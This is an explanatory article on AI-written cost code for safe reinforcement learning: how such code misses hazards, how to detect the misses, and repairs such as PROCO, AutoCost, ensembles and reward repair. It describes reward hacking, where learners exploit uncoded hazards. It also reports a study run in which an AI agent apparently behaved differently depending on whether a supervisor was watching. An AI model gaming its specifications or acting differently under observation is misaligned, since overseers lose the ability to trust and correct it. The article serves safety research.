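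*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) found that only 12.9–29.9% of generated specifications were valid and caught every inserted fault, though the valid ones let a verifier catch more than three quarters of the faults. Catching every fault is a strict standard, but it may be the more relevant one for a constrained learner, which can exploit a single missed hazard if it offers high reward.

A low score can also have harmless causes. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) generated programs that watch software for errors as it runs. These programs caught only 26 of 1,822 inserted faults that the existing tests had missed. But of the 30 uncaught faults the researchers inspected, 18 did not change the software's behaviour, and the tests had never triggered the other 12. Similarly, a vase placed in a corner that the robot never touches does not test the code.

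#### States where two programs disagree

A computer can compare two versions of the cost code on millions of states, and a person needs to examine only the states where they disagree. If the outputs are 0 or 1, a disagreement means exactly one version is wrong, but two versions that are both wrong about a state will agree, so the search will miss that error.

The results from Ron and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this would happen. The 21 faulty programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Suppose each program had returned a single 0 or 1, and a tester had compared a faulty one with another of the 48 chosen at random. The tester would have found no disagreement in about a quarter of cases. In most of the other cases, the two would have disagreed because the second program had no failures.

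The search should also focus on states near thresholds and on those the trained policy visits, because a small error, such as rounding the walker's limit up to 2.35, affects very few states.

### Warning signs during training

A training log can't prove that the code has missed something, but it can show when and where to look.

A reward higher than a safe policy could earn is one reason to investigate. For the walker, if the bonus for staying upright is 1 per step, running at the speed limit of 2.3415 m/s for 1,000 steps earns at most 1,000 × (1 + 2.3415), or about 3,342. A reward of 4,000 would require an average speed of at least 3 m/s, so the robot must have exceeded the limit.

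Most tasks have no such formula, so engineers have to estimate what a safe policy could earn. A high reward may mean only that the learner found a safe route nobody had thought of. Small errors are also hard to detect this way. With the limit rounded up to 2.35, the walker earns about 3,350, an increase of 0.25%, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. False alarms elsewhere in the code can lower the reward enough to hide a miss.

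The multiplier may fall when a learner finds a gap. Suppose the delivery robot first learns about the safe route and the flagged hazard, and its multiplier settles near 4. It then discovers the missed hazard, which has a reward of 9 and no coded cost. Its coded cost drops below the budget, the multiplier falls towards 1, and the average reward rises from 6.4 to about 9. A fall in the multiplier and a jump in reward are therefore worth investigating, although discovering a new safe route with a reward of 9 would produce the same log. If the robot finds the missed hazard at the start of training, the multiplier may never rise far enough for a fall to stand out.

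Visits can also cluster just outside the region that the code flags. A plot of the walker's speeds might show it running at 2.35 m/s for most of an episode, and anyone who compared that speed with the true limit of 2.3415 would find the rounding error. Correct code also produces a cluster, at the true limit, so a cluster shows which threshold most affects the policy but not whether that threshold is right. A robot that drives through a vase missing from the code may never come near a flagged state, so this plot would not reveal the problem. Comparing the places the policy visits before and after training might reveal it, if visits to the vase's position have become much more common.

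Another of Knox and colleagues' checks starts with a suspicious episode that someone has already found. The tester changes the episode as little as possible to remove the suspicious behaviour, then compares the net payoffs of the two versions. For the shop robot, passing a worker at 0.5 m has a higher payoff than passing at 1.5 m. If a person judges the wider pass to be clearly better, the code probably has a gap that training will reinforce.

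## What reduces the misses, and what does it cost?

Once a test has exposed a miss, someone has to change the code, the sensors or the training. PROCO, the method that produced the walker code, is the fullest published attempt to do this for generated cost code. Xue and colleagues designed it for offline learning, in which a policy learns from recordings and never acts during training. They removed the unsafe data from the recordings and set aside 100 unsafe states per task for testing the code. PROCO then works as follows:

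1. A language model receives the rule, the meaning of the observation and a request for a slightly conservative function, and writes the cost code.
2. The code has to flag every one of the unsafe states.
3. It also has to flag between 10% and 30% of the safe recorded states, which forces it to include a margin.
4. If the code fails either test, the language model receives the percentage and tries again, up to a limit of ten queries.
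5. A learned simulator predicts what would happen if the policy acted from recorded states, and the code labels the predictions as safe or unsafe.
6. An existing offline algorithm trains the policy on the recordings and the simulated violations.

The simulator is included because a recording without violations can still contain states from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a person stops a robot just before it hits a pillar. The last recorded state contains no violation, but the robot could not have avoided the pillar without the person's help. A policy that imitates the recording may steer the robot into the same position.

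PROCO's simulator consists of five neural networks, each of which predicts the next state. It adds random noise to the policy's actions to produce more varied accidents, and discards predictions without a violation. If the code flags any of the five predicted states, the step counts as unsafe. PROCO then estimates how bad things will get after action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\;\max_{s'}\,\min_{a'}\,Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

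Here $h(s)$ is positive if the code flags the state and zero or negative otherwise. The minimum corresponds to the robot choosing its safest action, and the maximum over $s'$ selects the worst of the five predictions. If $Q_h$ is positive for every action, PROCO treats the state as one from which the robot can't escape.

All of this depends on the code. If the code never reads the vase's position, a collision with the vase will be labeled 0 even if the simulator predicts it perfectly. Xue and colleagues prove that, for any recorded state, the danger estimate with PROCO is either positive or at least as high as the original algorithm's. But that estimate is of coded cost, so the proof doesn't cover dangers the code misses.

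### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline algorithms and measured the simulator's own cost. They divided costs by 10, so the limit of 1 allows a total cost of 10 per episode, although the training target is zero. Rewards are on a scale where 0 matches the worst recording and 1 matches the best.

| Algorithm | Reward, alone | Reward, with PROCO | True cost, alone | True cost, with PROCO | Tasks within the limit |
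|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 0.14 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0, then 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 0.11 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 1, then 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 0.19 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 2, then 8 |

Adding PROCO to FISOR cut the average cost by 94% and the average reward by 72%. FISOR alone broke the rules on every task, so some of the lost reward was never available to a safe policy. But on six of the 17 tasks, the reward with PROCO was 0.03 or less, hardly better than the worst recording. A robot that achieves almost nothing may have few chances to break a rule, so a low cost on those tasks is weak evidence that the code is good.

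PROCO also made some results worse. On the walker task, LSPC alone had a reward of 0.80 and no violations, but adding PROCO lowered the reward to 0.50 and raised the cost to 2.08. CAPS also did worse with PROCO, and its cost rose from 0.39 to 2.83. The benefit of good cost code therefore depends on the algorithm that uses it.

Removing or changing one part of PROCO at a time gives an idea of what each contributes when FISOR is the algorithm:

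| Version | Average reward | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No request for a conservative function | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No feedback on the code | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| At most one round of feedback | 0.16 | 1.35 |
| At most five rounds of feedback | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| No learned simulator | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Simulator looks five steps ahead, not one | 0.15 | 4.41 |
| DeepSeek R1 writes the code, not o4-mini | 0.14 | 0.97 |

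Asking for a conservative function adds one sentence to the prompt and lowers reward by 0.03 on average, but some tasks lose much more. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had no violations with or without the request, yet its reward was 0.81 without it and 0.48 with it.

Feedback also takes little time. Ten rounds took 12 minutes in a training run of about 2.7 hours on one graphics card. The unsafe states are harder to obtain, since someone must have recorded or staged real violations.

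### Two tasks that stayed over the limit

The two failures with FISOR were on the tasks PointButton1 and PointButton2, in which a robot must press the correct button, avoid the wrong ones and keep clear of obstacles. Their costs were 1.15 and 2.76. Faulty code, an inaccurate simulator or a weak learner could explain these failures, and changing any of the three changed the result.

| Version | True cost, PointButton1 | True cost, PointButton2 |
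|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.15 | 2.76 |
| No feedback on the code | 3.40 | 4.55 |
| No learned simulator | 2.84 | 4.32 |
| Simulator looks two steps ahead | 0.57 | 1.79 |
| CAPS in place of FISOR | 1.13 | 0.63 |

Looking two steps ahead brought PointButton1 within the limit, and switching to CAPS did the same for PointButton2. Neither change altered the rule or the prompt, so the code was probably not the only cause. But the reward was close to zero in both cases, and a robot that stays away from the buttons will avoid violations even if the code fails to detect some of them. The costs also varied between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.88.

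An engineer could separate the causes by running the cost code on the robot's observation at every step where the simulator records a violation, then counting the results. If the code returns 0, it missed the violation. If it returns 1, the code was right and the learner failed to avoid a state that the code flags. Xue and colleagues report only the totals.

### Matching the repair to the gap

PROCO's main repair is a wider margin, which suits gaps at thresholds. Other gaps need other repairs.

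| Gap | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is slightly off | A margin around the limit | The policy loses some permitted behaviour |
| The code leaves out an object | A longer list, or a default that flags anything unfamiliar | More false alarms near harmless objects |
| The sensors can't detect the hazard | A new sensor, or true positions from the simulator | Hardware, or a cost for hazards that the policy can't detect |
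| The rule is vague | Questions to the rule's author | The author's time |

A margin can help even when the cost function is correct. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained two standard constrained algorithms on a correct cost with a budget of zero, and both still committed violations. To fix this, they added a second cost, computed by a neural network with 41 parameters, which they found by evolutionary search. They started with 50 random networks, trained two agents with each, kept the 10% that led to the fewest true violations, and made altered copies of these for the next generation.

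The best network brought violations to zero for both algorithms on four tasks with a simple robot, but lost some reward. It had learned to assign a cost to the area around each hazard, so the search had in effect found a margin. A margin that He and colleagues set by hand also brought violations to zero but yielded much less reward.

The search takes a lot of compute because every generation requires training 100 agents. It also needs the true cost to decide which networks to keep. If generated code calculated that cost, a network that let agents drive through a vase the code had missed would be recorded as having no violations.

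No margin helps with an object that the code never reads:

```python
return 1 if gap_to_pillar < margin else 0     # gap_to_vase is never read
```

Changing `margin` moves the boundary around pillars. If the robot hits a vase in the middle of an empty room, the nearest pillar is several metres away, so the cost is 0 for any reasonable margin. A vase right beside a pillar might happen to fall inside the margin.

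A wide margin can even cause the collision. Suppose a robot 0.4 m wide takes the shortest route between a pillar and a vase that stand 1.2 m apart, keeping as close to the pillar as the code allows. With a margin of 0.3 m, it passes 0.5 m from the vase. With a margin of 0.9 m, its far side would be 1.3 m from the pillar, so it hits the vase.

**Objects.** The direct repair is to add the vase to the code, along with other objects that someone can think of. A broader repair reverses the default, so that the code lists what is harmless and flags everything else:

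```python
HARMLESS = {"floor", "goal", "push_box"}
for obj in state.objects:
    if obj.kind not in HARMLESS and obj.distance < 0.5:
        return 1
return 0
```

This version flags a vase, a dropped phone or a sleeping cat without naming any of them. It also flags a new doormat, and a robot with a budget of zero would have to avoid the door until someone added the doormat to the list. That error is easy to notice, which is the main argument for this default. The code can still miss harm done with a listed object, such as pushing the box into a corner, and it can't flag an object that the sensors don't report.

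**Sensors.** Xue and colleagues acknowledge that PROCO can't be used if the facts in a rule can't be worked out from the observation. A camera might capture those facts, but a vision model would then have to turn the images into costs. Each round of simulation in PROCO covers 500,000 steps. Code can label those in minutes, but a vision model that took one second per image would need almost six days. Xue and colleagues therefore limit the method to tasks in which the observation is a list of numbers.

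**Wording.** For the shop robot, a language model could usefully ask whether the rule covers customers and whether the distance should grow with speed. OpenAI's Codex translated difficult requirements far more accurately when a user could correct its interpretation, so a short exchange can help a lot. But a language model will tend to ask about words that look ambiguous, and may never ask about a harm the rule doesn't mention.

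Comparing several versions of a program can help an engineer ask better questions about the rule. In the missile-interceptor experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification didn't settle which of two equivalent angles to compare with a threshold, and the choice changed the answer when the two values were almost equal. An engineer who found a state where two versions disagreed could show that state to the rule's author and ask whether it should count as a violation.

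### Flagging a state if any program does

Training can also combine several programs. The strictest combination flags a state if any one of them does, so it misses a state only if every program misses it.

Suppose three programs each miss 4% of unsafe states, and their combination flags any state that at least one of them flags. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only 0.0064% of unsafe states. But if 3% of unsafe states involve a vase left out of the shared prompt, all three programs miss those states, and the combined miss rate is still just over 3%. Combining the programs also increases false alarms. If each program wrongly flags 5% of safe states and those errors are independent, the combination wrongly flags about 14%.

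The published evidence is about majority votes, which are less strict. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the rare, individual errors but couldn't correct an error that most of a group shared.

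Adding more programs may not help much. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs, the average share of problems solved without any failure rose from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs' errors were independent, hardly more than with three programs.

A majority vote handles false alarms better than the stricter arrangement, in which any one program can flag a state. The common geometric error in Ron and colleagues' programs made a circle too large, so the programs would report that three points didn't fit inside a given radius when they did. In cost code that flags points that don't fit, this would be a false alarm. Two correct programs would outvote it under majority voting, but it would stand under the stricter arrangement.

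A learned classifier provides a more independent check on the cost code than another program written from the same prompt. The classifier might flag the electrician whom the shop code ignores, while the code would still enforce the exact distance for the people it covers. Running both need not be slow, since the cost model that Li and colleagues trained has three layers of only 64 units. But a classifier that depends on the same incomplete description as the code will miss the same vase.

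No one appears to have tested this combination with generated code. AutoCost comes closest, because it adds a learned cost to an exact one. Its agents reached zero violations with both costs, but not with either alone. That result probably overstates the benefit of combining them, because He and colleagues used the true cost to choose the network that computes the learned one.

### Keeping the policy close to known behaviour

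Another approach leaves the cost code unchanged and limits how far training can change the policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a method that penalises a policy for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under a baseline policy. If the baseline seldom enters a hazard that the code misses, the penalty discourages the new policy from entering it often.

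Wachi and colleagues work out how much protection this gives against the misses of a safety filter. Let $\kappa$ be the share of unsafe outputs among those that the filter accepts from the original policy. Let $C$ measure how far the new policy has moved from that accepted set, with $C=1$ meaning that it hasn't moved at all:

$$C=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad \big|\Pr[\text{unsafe}]-\kappa\big|\le\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)} .$$

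For the delivery robot, we treat each route as an output and set the budget to zero. Suppose an early policy takes the route with the missed hazard on 1% of the trips that the code accepts and the safe route on the rest. With no limit on $C$, training ends with the robot taking the hazardous route on every trip, which corresponds to $C=100$. If training must keep $C$ at or below 2, the robot can take that route on at most 11% of trips.

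So the limit prevents most of the amplification but leaves the gap open. Even at $C=1$, the robot takes the hazard 1% of the time. The limit also applies equally to hazards and useful discoveries. If the rare route were a safe shortcut with a reward of 9, the same rule would also keep the robot to taking it 11% of the time, and its average reward would be about 6.3.

Wachi and colleagues add that sampling with such a limit isn't always safer than picking the highest-scoring response. If the reward model already ranks safe responses highest, as Skywork tended to, spreading the choice across more responses can mean choosing unsafe ones more often.

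The baseline also has to be safe, and training it on recordings without violations does not guarantee that. Xue and colleagues removed all violations from their recordings and trained one set of policies only to imitate what remained. Those policies had an average true cost of 4.44 and exceeded the limit on all 17 tasks. The recordings still contained safe states that soon lead to a violation, and small errors in imitation can take a robot into states that were never recorded.

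### Learning a rule from one-bit warnings

Sometimes an observer can tell that something dangerous has happened but can't write a rule for it. Gallego tested whether a language model could work out the rule from the observer's warnings. In his method, EPO-Safe, the model plans a series of moves and then learns which steps were dangerous. Each warning is a single bit that gives no reason or severity. After every three episodes, the model writes down rules for itself. Its weights never change, and it carries only these rules into the next round.

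In the world where a box can get stuck in a corner, models given only the visible reward usually took the damaging route. With warnings, the median run took the detour and reached the best true score, 43. One model wrote that entering the box's square was dangerous from the north and safe from the west. Across the test worlds, the models typically needed one or two rounds (5 to 15 episodes).

An engineer could give a rule like this to a language model that writes cost code. It would cover a case that the original rule left out, and a person could read it before it was used. But the rule about north and west fits only one layout. On a map with the corner on the other side, code based on it could miss the damage and flag the safe move. A better rule would mention corners, but a model that has seen only one map has little basis for writing one.

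False warnings did limited damage on average. When half of all harmless steps also produced a warning, the true score fell by an average of 15% across five worlds. The loss ranged from zero in two worlds to 59% in Absent Supervisor, where the agent should avoid a forbidden tile whether or not anyone is watching.

Gallego did not test missing warnings, which he expects to be worse. One of his results suggests why. In Absent Supervisor, the warning goes off only when the visible reward leaves out the penalty, so crossing the tile in front of the supervisor produces no warning. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the final round had no warnings, but the average true score was 25 instead of the possible 41. The agent had probably crossed the tile twice in front of the supervisor, since 25 is the average of one trip around the tile (41) and two supervised trips across it (17 each).

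The rules also cover only failures the agent has already experienced. That is acceptable in a simulator but not for a hazard that injures someone the first time. The warnings also have to come from something other than the cost code, such as a person with a button.

### Patching the code and training again

The remaining approach is to train a policy, look for violations, fix the code and repeat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends updating the evaluator along with the policy so that the policy can't settle into behavior that a fixed evaluator misses. Li and colleagues applied this approach to costs when they retrained a classifier, which brought a policy back under its cost limit.

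Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the process for rewards. They keep the reward function that a person wrote and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Each round trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its episodes with episodes from a reference policy. An evaluator picks the better episode in each pair, and the method fits $g$ to those choices while changing the reward as little as possible. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method keeps $g$ near zero for both episodes. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse episode's score over raising the better one's. For cost code, this would mean adding a cost to the behaviour that the code missed.

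On a set of tasks known for faulty rewards, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing one, and it needed far fewer comparisons. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the comparisons from the true reward, so the results don't show how well the method works with human judges.

The number of rounds depends on how many misses are worth exploiting. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of zero and a safe route worth 6, and its code misses four hazards worth 9, 8, 7 and 5. The first policy takes the hazard worth 9. After each patch, the next policy takes the most valuable hazard left, first the one worth 8 and then the one worth 7. The fourth policy takes the safe route, because the remaining hazard is worth only 5. A patch that is too narrow adds rounds. If it flags only the exact spot where the robot broke a vase, the next policy may break another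 vase a metre away.

The final code still omits the hazard worth 5. Testing the trained policy won't reveal the omission, because the robot has no reason to enter that hazard. If someone later closes the safe route for repairs and retrains the robot, the route through the hazard becomes the best one with no coded cost.
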